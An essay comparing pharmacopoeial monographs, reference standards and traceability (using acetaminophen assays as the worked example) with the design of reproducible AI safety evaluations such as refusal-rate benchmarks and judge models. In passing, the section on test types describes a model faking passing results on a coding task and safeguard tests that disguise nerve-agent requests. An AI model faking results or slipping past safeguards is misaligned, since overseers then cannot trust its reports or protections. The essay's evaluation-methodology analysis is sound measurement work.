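# Pharmacopoeial monographs and reference standards as a model for reproducible AI safety evaluations

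## Monographs, reference standards, traceability and AI safety evaluations

A pharmacopoeia is an official collection of quality standards for medicines. It contains a monograph for each substance or product, a public text that sets out what the substance or product must be, how to test it and what results are acceptable. Many tests also need a reference standard, a sample with an established property that laboratories use to compare their own samples or check their equipment. Together, the monograph and the reference standard let laboratories that have never been in contact get the same answer about the same medicine.

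Companies and government institutes now test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but they cannot take that kind of agreement for granted. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. This raises the question of what, if anything, AI safety testing could borrow from medicine.

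### Why a pharmacist can trust a distant laboratory

A pharmacist in Lisbon may dispense a tablet that a factory on another continent made and tested. The pharmacist has never seen the factory's laboratory and could not repeat its work. The test result is useful in Lisbon only because the laboratory followed a method that others had set and compared the tablet with a sample whose value others had assigned.

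According to USP, which publishes the United States Pharmacopeia, each monograph in it gives test methods for a medicine's identity, strength, purity and performance. Identity means that the substance is the medicine on the label. Strength is the amount of active ingredient, purity concerns what else the medicine contains, and performance includes whether a tablet releases its drug. A monograph starts from a manufacturer's own specifications and data.

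A written method is not enough by itself, because instruments differ. Suppose the method calls for dissolving the tablet and putting the solution through a detector whose signal grows in proportion to the amount of drug. One laboratory gets a signal of 1,960, which is not yet an amount of anything. It then runs a solution of the reference standard that contains 0.100 milligrams per millilitre, and gets 2,000. The tablet solution therefore contains

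0.100 × 1,960 / 2,000 = 0.098 milligrams per millilitre.

A second laboratory, with an older and less sensitive detector, gets 1,470 for the tablet and 1,500 for the standard. The same calculation again gives 0.098, because the detector's sensitivity cancels out. This is the main purpose of reference standards, although laboratories also use them to identify substances and control impurities.

If the value on the vial is wrong, however, both laboratories will be wrong. Somebody has to have measured the vial against a better standard, and that standard against a better one still. Traceability means that a result can be followed back to a stated reference through a documented chain of comparisons, each of which adds some uncertainty. *Metrological Traceability*, a guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a baby aspirin as an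 example. The tablet's 81 milligrams of acetylsalicylic acid may be traceable to the kilogram, but the International System of Units does not define aspirin, so chemists have to agree separately on what they are weighing. Owning a well-calibrated balance is not enough, because traceability belongs to a particular result, and whoever reports that result has to document the chain behind it.

### Who does what

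Pharmacopoeias write the methods and issue the samples. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), enforces the standards, many of which get their legal force from a federal act of 1938. The FDA also decides which medicines may be sold, and USP warns that meeting a monograph is not a licence to market a medicine.

Europe's common pharmacopoeia is based on a treaty instead. The Council of Europe adopted it in 1964, and the monographs are legally binding in the states that have ratified it. The European Medicines Agency's page *European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare* lists 39 member states and 28 observers. That directorate, the EDQM, prepares the texts with a network of over 800 experts from regulators, industry and universities. According to EDQM's *Structure*, it also has a catalogue of over 3,000 reference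 standards and stores nearly 30,000 samples, some at 80 degrees below zero, with a second site for emergency stocks.

Manufacturers test their own products against these standards, and official medicines control laboratories test products for governments. The EDQM coordinates a network of the official laboratories, partly so that they will recognise one another's results. This recognition is the institutional half of the answer to the pharmacist's problem, because a country that accepts its neighbour's test need not pay to repeat it. Accreditation also helps, because an outside body confirms that a laboratory is competent to carry out specific tasks, though it does not thereby approve any product the laboratory tests.

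Pharmacopoeias rely on national measurement institutes. According to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), each country has one, which maintains the national measurement standards to which other laboratories link their own. NPL has done this for the United Kingdom since 1900, and NIST does it for the United States. NIST also sells certified reference materials. A certified reference material comes with a certificate that gives a value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability.

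National institutes could disagree with each other. States act together on measurement through the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which has 64 member states, and 259 institutes take part in an arrangement for showing that their standards and certificates are equivalent. A 2018 decision defined all the units of the international system by constants of nature, so no unit depends on a particular object any longer.

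Vaccines and other biological medicines do not fit this scheme, and they may matter most for AI. They are too complex to characterise by physical and chemical methods alone, and their activity cannot be expressed in units such as the gram. Laboratories have to measure what the medicine does in a living or immunological test system, and *Standardisation*, from the British institute for biological standards (NIBSC), calls such tests inherently variable. The remedy is a common reference sample. The World Health Organization (WHO) arranges collaborative studies in which several laboratories test a candidate sample by a range of methods. An expert committee then recommends whether to adopt it, and WHO may assign it a value in International Units, which rest on an agreed preparation and an agreed number rather than a constant of nature. According to WHO's *Providing International biological reference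 standards*, custodian laboratories keep the samples and distribute them to manufacturers and national control laboratories. NIBSC develops and distributes more than 90% of these standards.

### An AI safety evaluation as a procedure

An AI safety evaluation has five parts: a model, a set of tasks, a protocol, a scorer and a reported number. Suppose an institute wants to know how well a model can break into computers. It picks one exact version of the model and sets up 100 practice machines, each with a weakness and a secret string of characters that only an intruder could read. The protocol, in the full sense, includes the tasks and the scoring, along with choices that are easy to overlook, such as the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of steps and attempts it gets, and the sampling settings, which control how random its output is. The scorer can be a short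 program that checks the string. The institute then reports that the model broke into 63 of the 100 machines.

That number applies to the model only under those conditions. Another institute that allows twice as many steps might get 75, and neither would have made a mistake. A team more skilled at elicitation (prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do) might get 80.

Possolo and colleagues discuss a count of the same form, in which a technician finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white blood cells. They regard it as trivial to call such a count traceable to the number one. The result needs a standard for what counts as a neutrophil, perhaps a varied collection of images with descriptions, and a statement of uncertainty, which they put at plus or minus 8. The score on the practice machines needs both too. Its standard has to cover whether it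 counts as a break-in if the model guessed the string or got it through a fault in the institute's own set-up. Many tasks have no string to check, only a long answer in ordinary language. Another language model, called a judge model, often grades these answers, and its criteria for success become part of the measurement.

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that many evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured and that some presentations of results leave out error bars. It lists as open questions how far scores depend on the choice of prompt and how to validate a judge model.

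The type of property being tested also matters. The break-in test measures capability, or what the model can do when it tries. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. A tester might give it a programming job that it cannot finish honestly and count how often it fakes a passing result. A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold, for instance by disguising requests for nerve agent instructions in many ways and counting how often the instructions get through.

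Capability, propensity and safeguard tests call for different conduct from the tester. In a capability test, the tester should try as hard as possible to elicit the capability, since a low score may only mean weak elicitation. The same effort can ruin a propensity test, because the prompt may itself produce the behaviour the tester hoped to observe. In a safeguard test, the result depends on the attacker's skill, so a score means little without a description of the attack. A single standard method for "AI safety" is therefore unlikely, just as a pharmacopoeia has no single test for "quality".

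The institutions for this work are young. Ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator. The network has finished its first guidance document, which *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises. The guidance covers defining objectives, choosing settings and scoring that allow comparison, elicitation and record-keeping. Measurement institutes have also become involved. NPL set the official launch of a Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November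 2026, and its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists among the centre's aims methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying uncertainty.

### Four words that cause trouble

A bathroom scale has good repeatability if a person who steps on it three times in a minute gets nearly the same weight each time. If the scales at home, at the gym and at the clinic also agree that morning, the measurement has good reproducibility. As the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), defines the terms, repeatability requires the same procedure, operators, equipment and place over a short time, while reproducibility involves different places, operators and equipment. Both differ from accuracy, which is closeness to the true value. Three scales that all read two kilograms too high agree with each other but are inaccurate.

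Drift is a gradual or unannounced change that alters results. If a scale shows two kilograms more than it did in January, its spring may have weakened or its owner may have gained weight. *Instrumental drift*, a glossary entry from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), covers only changes in the instrument, such as the weakened spring. AI testing needs the wider sense, because a company can change a model without renaming it, and a tester cannot tell from a new score alone whether the model or the test set-up has changed.

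Contamination has two unrelated meanings. A medicine is contaminated when something harmful has got into it. Test-set contamination means that the test questions or answers were in the model's training data, so the score can go up without any gain in ability.

### Three proposals

"Do for AI what the pharmacopoeias do for medicines" is really three proposals, and they do not stand or fall together.

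One option is to write public monographs. For each property worth testing, an official text would fix the tasks, the protocol, the scorer and perhaps the acceptable result. Institutes would no longer disagree merely because one of them allowed more steps. However, published tasks can end up in the next model's training data, whereas publishing a tablet's test does not change the tablet, although a dishonest manufacturer might adapt to it. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. In a piece that AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons.

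Another proposal is to issue reference standards. The closest equivalent to the vial would be a reference model, an AI model that its keeper leaves unchanged and that every laboratory tests alongside the new one. If most institutes get 40 out of 100 on the reference model and one gets 25, that institute should check its set-up before reporting any other results. The tasks could stay secret from everyone outside the participating institutes. But the arithmetic with the two detectors worked because a weak detector lowers the signals from the standard and the tablet in the same proportion. A clumsy prompt may not lower the scores of an old model and a new one equally. The reference sample has to behave in the test as the real samples do, a property metrologists call commutability.

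The most ambitious proposal is a traceability chain, which would link a score to a reference outside the laboratory that produced it. Thermometers agree because their scales rest on physical fixed points such as the freezing point of water. AI safety metrics lack that kind of grounding, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), and a tendency to deceive has no obvious equivalent of a freezing point. This may not rule out traceability, since the chain for a biological standard can end in an agreed sample. But under NIST's policy, traceability alone does not guarantee that a result is fit for its purpose, because the uncertainty may still be too large for the decision at hand.

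The evidence on these proposals is of very different kinds: legal rules, measurement theory, comparisons between laboratories, controlled experiments, decades-long records, reports of single disasters and surveys of current standards. A trial across many laboratories can show how much results vary, while one poisoned batch that passed its test shows only that such a failure is possible. It therefore makes sense to consider each kind separately, comparing AI with medicines and physical quantities.

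## How the US and European pharmacopoeias make a monograph and its reference standard

Pharmacopoeias publish their working rules as well as their standards. The rules are evidence of how the system is designed, and they are easiest to follow through a single medicine, such as the painkiller acetaminophen, which most of the world calls paracetamol.

### One monograph, part by part

The *Acetaminophen* monograph in the 38th edition of USP covers the drug substance, the powder from which companies make tablets. Its opening definition requires the powder to contain between 98.0% and 102.0% acetaminophen, excluding moisture. The upper limit exceeds 100% to allow for measurement error. The monograph's public preview still shows the same range.

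Most of the tests use liquid chromatography. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a narrow column packed with fine particles. Substances cling to the particles for different lengths of time, so they come out one after another. A detector records each one as a peak whose size is proportional to the amount of that substance.

For identification, the sample's main peak has to appear at the same time as the reference standard's. A match on one test is weak evidence, since different substances can produce peaks at the same time. An identification test may therefore combine several procedures, and USP's *Monograph Components*, part of its general rules for all monographs, requires a sample to pass every one. A product that fails is mislabelled, adulterated or both.

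The assay measures how much acetaminophen the powder contains. USP fixes the column's dimensions, packing and temperature (35 °C), the flow rate, the injection volume (5 microlitres), the detector wavelength and a ten-minute programme for changing the mixture of liquids. These settings serve the same purpose as the step limits and sampling settings in an AI evaluation protocol.

The monograph also contains system suitability tests, which check whether the equipment is working well enough for the result to count. In the assay, the laboratory injects the standard solution repeatedly, and the peaks may vary by no more than 1.0% (as a relative standard deviation). The impurity test has a more demanding check, in which the laboratory injects a mixture of acetaminophen and two related compounds, and the instrument has to separate their peaks by a stated margin. Without this check, a laboratory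 with a worn-out column might report an impure sample as clean because the impurity's peak had merged with a bigger one.

The impurity limits for acetaminophen differ by up to fifty-fold. The drug may contain up to 0.05% of each of three related compounds, but only 0.005% of 4-aminophenol and 0.001% of p-chloroacetanilide. Any impurity that the monograph does not name may reach 0.05%, and the total for this test may reach 0.1%. The analyst can calculate the amount of some of these compounds using another compound's standard. For example, one compound produces only 38% of the detector signal that the same amount of another produces, so the analyst uses the second compound's standard and divides by 0.38.

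The monograph then limits the ash left by burning to 0.1% and the weight lost in drying at 105 degrees to 0.5%. It also requires the powder to be stored in tight, light-resistant containers and lists the six reference standards that the tests need. Instructions for common techniques are in general chapters, which many monographs share. According to USP's *Identifying Official Text*, a chapter numbered below 1,000 becomes compulsory for a medicine when the medicine's monograph, the general rules or another compulsory chapter refers to it.

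A batch must pass every test in the monograph, so one that is 99.9% acetaminophen still fails if it contains 0.002% p-chloroacetanilide. A pharmacopoeia can also publish a method without setting limits. In June, USP (2026) published draft methods for several biological medicines and left the limits to the regulator. AI institutes could likewise agree on how to measure a dangerous ability before they agree on how much of it is acceptable.

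### From a manufacturer's data to an official text

Under USP's *Rules and Procedures of the 2025-2030 Council of Experts* (2026), outside parties can ask for a new or revised standard, and USP's staff and expert committees can start one themselves. USP says its laboratories "may" evaluate the procedures a manufacturer submits, so the rules do not guarantee that anyone repeats the manufacturer's work at this stage.

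USP had no monograph for acetaminophen injection. It first released methods as an "emerging standard", an early draft that companies and regulators can comment on, and then proposed a monograph. The briefing to USP's *Acetaminophen Injection* names the brand of column used to validate each procedure and says when the drug's peak typically appears, which is about four minutes in the assay. A laboratory using a different brand can check its column against that time.

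USP publishes the proposal in its *Pharmacopeial Forum* and allows at least 90 days for comment. If the proposal needs a new reference standard, USP normally waits to publish it until it has received suitable bulk material. Comments are public unless the commenters mark them confidential, and USP posts a summary of the significant ones with the experts' replies. USP has to republish a changed proposal only if the changes add requirements or make existing ones stricter.

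An expert committee then votes. USP has 28 such committees, with more than 350 volunteers appointed for the current five-year cycle (USP, 2025). Members must act as individuals, not for their employers. Those with a conflict of interest may provide information and join the discussion after disclosing it, but they may not vote or lead the work. USP does not publish their disclosure statements, so outsiders have to trust it to apply the rule.

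An approved text normally becomes official six months after publication. Anyone may appeal within the first 60 days. The reviewers mainly check whether the committee followed the proper process, and they may consider some questions of fact but not scientific judgement. For example, an appeal could succeed by showing that the committee gave too little notice, but not by arguing that it chose a poor method.

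This process can take years. USP proposed revisions to two chapters on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in 2023 and scheduled them to become official in December 2025, according to *USP informs about Monographs affected by the Revision of NMR Chapters*. USP has a faster route for errors, shortages and threats to patients, which can skip public comment and does not allow appeals. It revised its heparin monograph urgently in 2008, after adulterated batches had passed the existing tests.

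The European process is broadly similar. Groups of experts draft the texts, the EDQM publishes the drafts for comment, and the European Pharmacopoeia Commission, made up of national delegations, adopts them. USP also harmonises some standards with other pharmacopoeias. The responsible USP committee still has to approve a harmonised text even if USP's representative has agreed to it.

These procedures do not guarantee that monographs stay up to date. In its 35th edition, USP still had analysts test acetaminophen for the impurity p-chloroacetanilide by shaking a gram of the drug with ether for half an hour, centrifuging the mixture, and spotting the liquid onto a coated plate beside a solution of known strength. The FDA had put the acetaminophen monograph on a list of high priorities for updating in November 2010, according to USP (2011). By the 38th edition, liquid chromatography had replaced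 the plate method.

Many monographs besides acetaminophen's were outdated. American Pharmaceutical Review's *USP Monograph Modernization Initiative* reports that USP identified about 700 outdated monographs in 2005 and that the list later grew to over 2,600. Rules are good evidence of how people designed a system, including who can object and who votes, but poor evidence of how well it performs. Experiments are needed to find out whether laboratories that follow a monograph get the same answer.

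### How a vial gets its value

A new or revised monograph may require a reference standard that does not exist yet. According to an older edition of USP's chapter on reference standards, USP then obtains a batch of the substance, generally from a major manufacturer, and several laboratories test it. USP has to know how pure the material is, but it can use material that is not perfectly pure.

USP prefers to determine how much of a new lot is the drug by mass balance, in which chemists measure everything in the powder that is not the drug and subtract it from the total. It compares the new lot with the old one only as a confirmation because, according to its *FAQs* on reference standards, the old lot's uncertainty would carry over into the new one.

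Suppose a powder contains 0.15% water, 0.05% leftover solvent and 0.05% inorganic material. That leaves 99.75% organic material. If chromatography shows that 0.15% of the organic material consists of related impurities, the purity is

99.75% × (1 − 0.0015) = 99.6%.

Mass balance subtracts only what the chemists find, so they count any contaminant their methods miss as part of the drug.

Quantitative nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures the drug directly. In a strong magnetic field, hydrogen atoms absorb radio waves at frequencies that depend on their position in the molecule, and the area of each signal is proportional to the number of atoms producing it. The chemist weighs the drug together with a different substance of known purity, the internal standard, and measures both at once. Then

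P(drug) = P(std) × [S(drug) / S(std)] × [H(std) / H(drug)] × [M(drug) / M(std)] × [m(std) / m(drug)],

where P is purity, S the area of the chosen signal, H the number of hydrogen atoms per molecule that contribute to it, M the molar mass and m the mass weighed out. The method does not need an earlier sample of the same drug. At its best it has a standard uncertainty of about 0.1%, although laboratories find that hard to achieve routinely, and an impurity whose signal overlaps the drug's can spoil the result. Because the two methods fail in different ways, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone.

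Europe's practice is much the same. According to EDQM's *Purposes and Uses of European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards*, the content of an assay standard is usually determined by mass balance, using data from a study across several laboratories. EDQM's own laboratory also characterises candidate batches, and EDQM reports that it is now accredited for 21 analytical techniques, including NMR. The European Pharmacopoeia Commission adopts the finished standard. At USP, an expert committee must approve each new standard by ballot, but the Council of Experts can let staff approve later lots of an existing one.

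USP prints the assigned value on the vial's label, its certificate or both. The certificate repeats the label text and gives molecular information, handling advice and occasionally a typical chromatogram, but it does not describe the test results in full. USP treats those results, including the separate figures for water, solvents and impurities, as proprietary. A buyer can therefore learn that the purity is 99.6%, but not how closely the laboratories agreed on it. An AI institute that issued a reference model with a certified score but no supporting data would be asking users for the same trust without having USP's long record.

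Most of USP's current reference standard lots have no expiry date. USP checks its stock regularly instead, and if a lot becomes unsuitable, it notifies everyone who bought that lot from USP in the previous 12 months. The only lot USP names as having an expiry date is the batch of prednisone tablets that laboratories use to check dissolution equipment. USP does not guarantee a vial once a customer has opened it.

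When a lot runs out, laboratories can typically keep using vials they already own for three to twelve months. The EDQM also allows an overlap. Its *List of European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards* (2025) lists batch 4 of 1-nonadecanol as on sale from 13 January and batch 3 as valid until the end of that month. Biological standards are harder to replace, because many of them define the unit of activity themselves and chemists cannot work out their value by subtraction.

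### The assay calculation

A laboratory now has a batch of a drug to test and a vial of reference standard with an assigned purity of 99.6%. It makes a standard solution containing 0.500 milligrams per millilitre and a sample solution containing 0.505. The standard gives a peak of 10,000 and the sample a peak of 10,120. The content of the batch is

content = (sample peak / standard peak) × (standard concentration / sample concentration) × purity of the standard

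= (10,120 / 10,000) × (0.500 / 0.505) × 99.6%

= 1.012 × 0.9901 × 99.6% = 99.8%.

The sample's peak was 1.2% larger, mostly because its solution was 1% stronger. The result is within limits of 98.0% to 102.0%, so the batch passes this test. The formula in the acetaminophen monograph leaves out the last term because analysts can include the purity when they calculate the standard solution's concentration.

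An error in the standard's assigned purity causes an error in the test result. If the standard were really 97.6% pure, the batch's true content would be 97.8%, which is below the limit, but every laboratory that relied on the label would still get 99.8% and pass the batch. That is why the pharmacopoeias put much more work into the standard than a laboratory puts into any one test.

### Primary standards, secondary standards and intended use

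Official vials are expensive, and a factory may run the same assay every day, so many companies make a secondary standard. This is a larger batch of their own material, whose value they determine by comparing it with the official primary standard. EDQM (2016) explains that establishing a secondary standard takes less testing than establishing a primary one, and that the user has to justify the choice. European manufacturing rules allow secondary standards once the company has demonstrated and documented their traceability to a primary standard.

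Comparing a company's standard with the official one adds uncertainty, so the company's standard is never better than the official one. The pharmacopoeias leave its preparation to the company. EDQM offers only the general information in its chapter on reference standards, and USP gives no guidance. In a dispute over whether a product meets a USP standard, only results obtained with the specified USP reference standard are conclusive.

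Even a primary standard is meant for specific uses. EDQM establishes its standards exclusively for the uses in its official texts, and anyone who uses one for another purpose has to show that it is suitable. One reason is that a standard for identification only has to give the right spectrum or peak, so its makers may never have measured its purity, and USP warns users not to assume that it is 100%. Another is that the mixtures laboratories use for system suitability contain impurities on purpose.

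Even an assay standard can give misleading results in a different assay. For example, chromatography separates the drug from a related acid, but a test of total acidity would count both. EDQM does, however, accept that a standard for assaying a drug substance may also serve for the finished product if it meets specific criteria. The same caution would apply in AI testing, where institutes could not assume that a reference model chosen to check their set-up for hacking tests would also reveal a faulty test of deception.

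### Legal force and money

USP's standards have legal force in the United States and elsewhere, and USP counts more than 40 countries that have written them into law. In the European Union, Annex I to Directive 2001/83/EC, the main law on human medicines, makes European Pharmacopoeia monographs applicable to every substance they cover, as Measurlabs' *Pharmaceutical raw material testing* notes.

According to USP's *FAQs* on compliance, a medicine must meet its monograph if tested at any time from production to expiry, but USP does not fix how often a manufacturer must test. A company may use other methods for routine testing, at the risk that an official laboratory will buy a packet and run the monograph's test. Passing the monograph's tests is not always sufficient. In an older edition of USP's general rules, *Monograph Components* calls for additional tests where a new manufacturing process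 or an outside source may have introduced impurities that the monograph's tests do not cover.

A monograph's official status can also delay drug applications. Pharmaceutical Technology reported in 2019 that the FDA had held up applications whose proposed specifications did not match the current monograph. Under a newer procedure, the applicant can ask USP to revise the monograph while the FDA is still reviewing the drug.

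Manufacturers contribute data and bulk material, and the committee members are volunteers. In both systems, the body that publishes the test also sells laboratories the vials of material needed to run it, and the full monographs require a subscription. In its January catalogue, USP (2025) charged $855 for 2 milligrams of a system suitability mixture of the diabetes drug acarbose and seven impurities. Many of the vials in the EDQM's list from the same month cost 79 euros, but the products are too different for a fair comparison of prices.

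Critics can object that USP gains financially when a monograph calls for more reference standards, and that its customers cannot turn to a competitor for a conclusive result. But chemists cannot run these tests without well-characterised material, and sales let USP, a private non-profit, pay for that work without relying on government funding. USP's rules also give outside volunteers the vote on new standards.

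That separation is only partial. USP's chief executive, or someone they choose, chairs the Council of Experts. The chair approves committee appointments and makes the first decision on every appeal. None of this shows that sales have influenced a monograph, but the rules leave that possible.

### Reference standards without a vial

In December 2025, USP changed its rules so that a reference standard no longer has to be a physical object. USP now defines digital reference standards as datasets that represent the identity of a substance, its quantity or both. In January, USP (2026) announced a major effort to develop them, along with test methods that laboratory software can read.

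NMR shows how such a dataset could work. The frequencies at which a molecule's hydrogen atoms absorb, and the way neighbouring atoms split the signals, are properties of the molecule. Chemists can measure them once on an authentic sample and store the numbers. Software can then calculate the spectrum the substance should give at a different magnet strength and compare it with an unknown sample's spectrum.

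The system still uses physical samples. Ben Shapiro, who heads USP's digital standards unit, says in Healthcare Packaging's *USP to Lead Development of Digital Quality Standards for the “Digital-First” Workflow* that each dataset will be traceable to an authentic USP material and will go through the usual laboratory testing, comment and ballot. USP also provided for new versions to replace old datasets, with limits on how long laboratories may use the old ones.

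USP's *Digital Standards* (2026) points out that data do not degrade or need shipping, and suggests that they could reduce differences between laboratories. USP has a product to sell, and the claim about laboratories is not yet supported by a trial. USP was still looking for partners for a pilot this year. Shapiro told Hanton in *Digital Standards Enable Modernization of Drug Discovery and Manufacturing* that the main obstacle was uncertainty, since manufacturers fear that an unfamiliar kind of standard could delay their applications. In June, USP's Michael Levy still called digital standards "emerging" in *Digital Standards Aim to Modernize Quality Assurance Without Compromising Confidence* (2026).

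Unlike a dataset, a physical standard also corrects for a weak detector, because it goes through the same instrument as the sample. A stored spectrum does not change when the detector does, so a laboratory using one needs another check on its equipment. AI institutes would face the same choice with a reference model. They could circulate a file of its past answers and scores, which would cost little and let everyone check their scoring. But an institute would have to run the model again to find out whether its own tools or settings had changed.

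## Measurement theory: what makes a result traceable, and whether an AI safety score can be

Rerunning a reference model can reveal that an institute's own set-up has changed, but it does not make the institute's scores traceable in the stricter sense used in metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology defines traceability as a property of a result, and NIST has adopted that definition as policy. In practice, a traceable result needs a specified measurand (the quantity intended to be measured), a stated reference, an unbroken chain of calibrations to that reference, and an uncertainty at every link. A refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is a convenient score to test against these conditions.

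### The definition, clause by clause

Possolo and colleagues, in their guide to NIST's policy, ask that the property being measured be particular and clearly defined. NIST's certificate for a tin solution, for instance, defines the measurand as the total concentration of tin, expressed as a mass fraction. "The model's refusal rate" is much less definite. It could mean the share of a fixed list of 400 requests that the model declines, or the share of all the harmful requests that real users send. A reply that declines and then gives half the answer could count as a refusal or as an answer.

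The reference can be a unit as laboratories realise it in practice, a measurement procedure, or a measurement standard such as a certified sample. The laboratory also has to state when it used the reference, since references change. An institution does not qualify as a reference. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not!* (Theodorsson, 2022) warns against the common belief that a result can be traceable to the producer of a reference material. "Traceable to NIST" makes sense only as shorthand for traceable to a unit or standard that NIST maintains. By the same logic, a safety score is not traceable just because a government institute produced it.

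Running a reference standard through the same detector as the tablet is a calibration, so it forms one link in the traceability chain. For each link, NIST asks for a description of the measuring system, a full specification of the reference, and evidence that both were in proper condition when the laboratory compared them.

AI developers keep similar-looking records, such as which model version ran on which data with which code. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, regard such records as an audit trail rather than a chain of calibrations. An outsider can use a good audit trail to reconstruct how a score was produced, but the score is still not linked to a value established elsewhere. Li and Plebani add that a carefully curated dataset is not a certified reference material, because it does not pass on an assigned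 value. A list of harmful requests therefore does not become a reference standard just because every institute uses it.

### Adding up the uncertainty

Suppose the official standard for a medicine has a relative uncertainty of 0.1%. Comparing a company's own standard with it adds 0.3%, and the day's assay adds 0.5%. If the errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel, so the laboratory adds the squares and takes the root:

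√(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.5²) = √0.35 ≈ 0.6%.

Doubling the combined uncertainty of 0.59% gives a margin of about 1.2%, which should cover the true value roughly 95% of the time. A batch that assays at 99.8%, plus or minus 1.2%, is therefore within the limits of 98.0% to 102.0%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest term, the assay. Halving the assay's contribution would reduce the combined uncertainty to 0.40%, while a perfect official standard would reduce it only to 0.58%.

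The part of a refusal rate's uncertainty that comes from random sampling is easy to calculate. If a model declines 900 of 1,000 requests drawn at random from a large pool, the standard uncertainty from sampling is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point.

The choice of scorer can matter far more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer, and used every scorer to grade 13 open models' responses to every set of prompts. They generated each response once, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the responses unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The harshest scorer marked almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe, while the most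 lenient required specific harmful details.

That spread does not belong under the square root with the other uncertainties, because an uncertainty describes doubt about one quantity and these scorers define "unsafe" differently. The institute has to specify which quantity it means before it can state how uncertain the result is.

### Three kinds of quantity

Some quantities are traceable to the International System of Units (SI). The mass of drug in a tablet, for example, is traceable to the kilogram. A few AI measurements also belong in this group, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) includes the energy use and voltages of the hardware.

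Somebody has to classify a model's reply before it can be counted as a refusal. Possolo and colleagues accept that a classification may be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, but not to the SI. To identify the species of ginkgo plant material, NIST staff sequenced its DNA and stated their confidence on a four-step scale from "ambiguous" to "most confident", because a species identification has no plus-or-minus uncertainty. A measurement institute could certify a collection of model replies as refusals or non-refusals in much the same way, and others could check their judge models against it. Classification is getting more attention in metrology, and the draft fourth edition of the JCGM's metrology vocabulary (2023) has a separate chapter on it.

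Other quantities get their value from a sample, as International Units do. Outside biology, the international committee that oversees measurement decided in 2015 that certain isotope ratios, which chemists cannot yet link to the SI, should be traceable to recognised materials instead. A result can depend on a sample even when it is reported in a familiar unit. Laboratories report anti-Müllerian hormone in nanograms, but according to *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone*, the origins of that nanogram are unclear, and it was carried from one test to the next by comparing serum samples.

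An AI institute could likewise declare that a reference model has 100 units of refusal. A laboratory testing a biological medicine can measure how much of a new batch has the same effect as a given dose of the standard, which gives a ratio. Models have no dose, so their refusals can't be compared this way. Suppose the reference model declines 80% of blunt requests and 20% of disguised ones, while a new model declines 90% and 60%. The new model refuses about 1.1 times as often on blunt requests and three times as often on disguised ones, so no single number of units describes it. Perrier distinguishes ratio scales, such as energy, which have a true zero, from ordinal scales, such as leaderboards, which give only the order. A general tendency to refuse is probably ordinal at best.

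Mineralogists rank a specimen's hardness on the Mohs scale, an ordinal scale, by finding which of ten reference minerals, from talc to diamond, it scratches. A ranked set of frozen models could work similarly, provided the models kept their order under different protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results are partly encouraging. When they excluded the harshest scorer, Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest of the 13 models, and two models whose makers had removed their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. But a model adapted for finance ranged over nine positions. Such a scale might reliably identify the extremes and still be of little use for the models in between.

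That leaves method-defined measurands, such as the amount of drug that dissolves in a set apparatus in 30 minutes. Only results from the same documented and widely accepted procedure can be compared. The *Glossary* (2023) of the JCTLM, a joint committee on traceability in laboratory medicine, makes the procedure an essential part of the definition of an enzyme's activity. A creatine kinase result, for example, refers to how fast a particular indicator substance changes under a named reference procedure. This is respectable metrology, and the procedure's inputs, such as temperature and volume, can be traceable to the SI.

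CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, decided which method-defined quantities national institutes could list in the BIPM's database of recognised capabilities. A quantity must fall within the committee's field, rest on an internationally agreed method, be a stable reference point over time without depending on one specific material, and come from a method at the top of a calibration hierarchy rather than from a routine test. Acidity (pH) and some enzyme activities meet these criteria. The moisture content of grain does not, because national oven methods vary widely. Nor does protein by the Kjeldahl method, which measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the food.

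A refusal rate would do badly at present. Institutes have no internationally agreed protocol for measuring it, and no lower-level tests are calibrated against it. It usually depends on one particular list of prompts and on a judge model that its provider may change or withdraw. Institutes could solve much of this by agreeing on a protocol and keeping a fixed copy of the judge, but they would still have to decide what to call the result. For quantities that fail, CCQM recommends a narrower definition, such as reporting the nitrogen in food instead of the protein. The AI equivalent is to report the share of a named set of prompts that a named judge marks as refused, without calling it "safety".

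### Whether a procedure is all there is

The argument that AI scores can at best be method-defined rests on a contrast with chemistry. A chemist who replaces a worn-out column is still measuring the same quantity, milligrams of acetaminophen, and can ask which column measured it more accurately. An evaluator who replaces the scorer has no scorer-independent refusal rate to check the results against. If the result depends on the procedure, and nothing outside the procedure shows which version is right, two laboratories can measure the same quantity only by following the same procedure.

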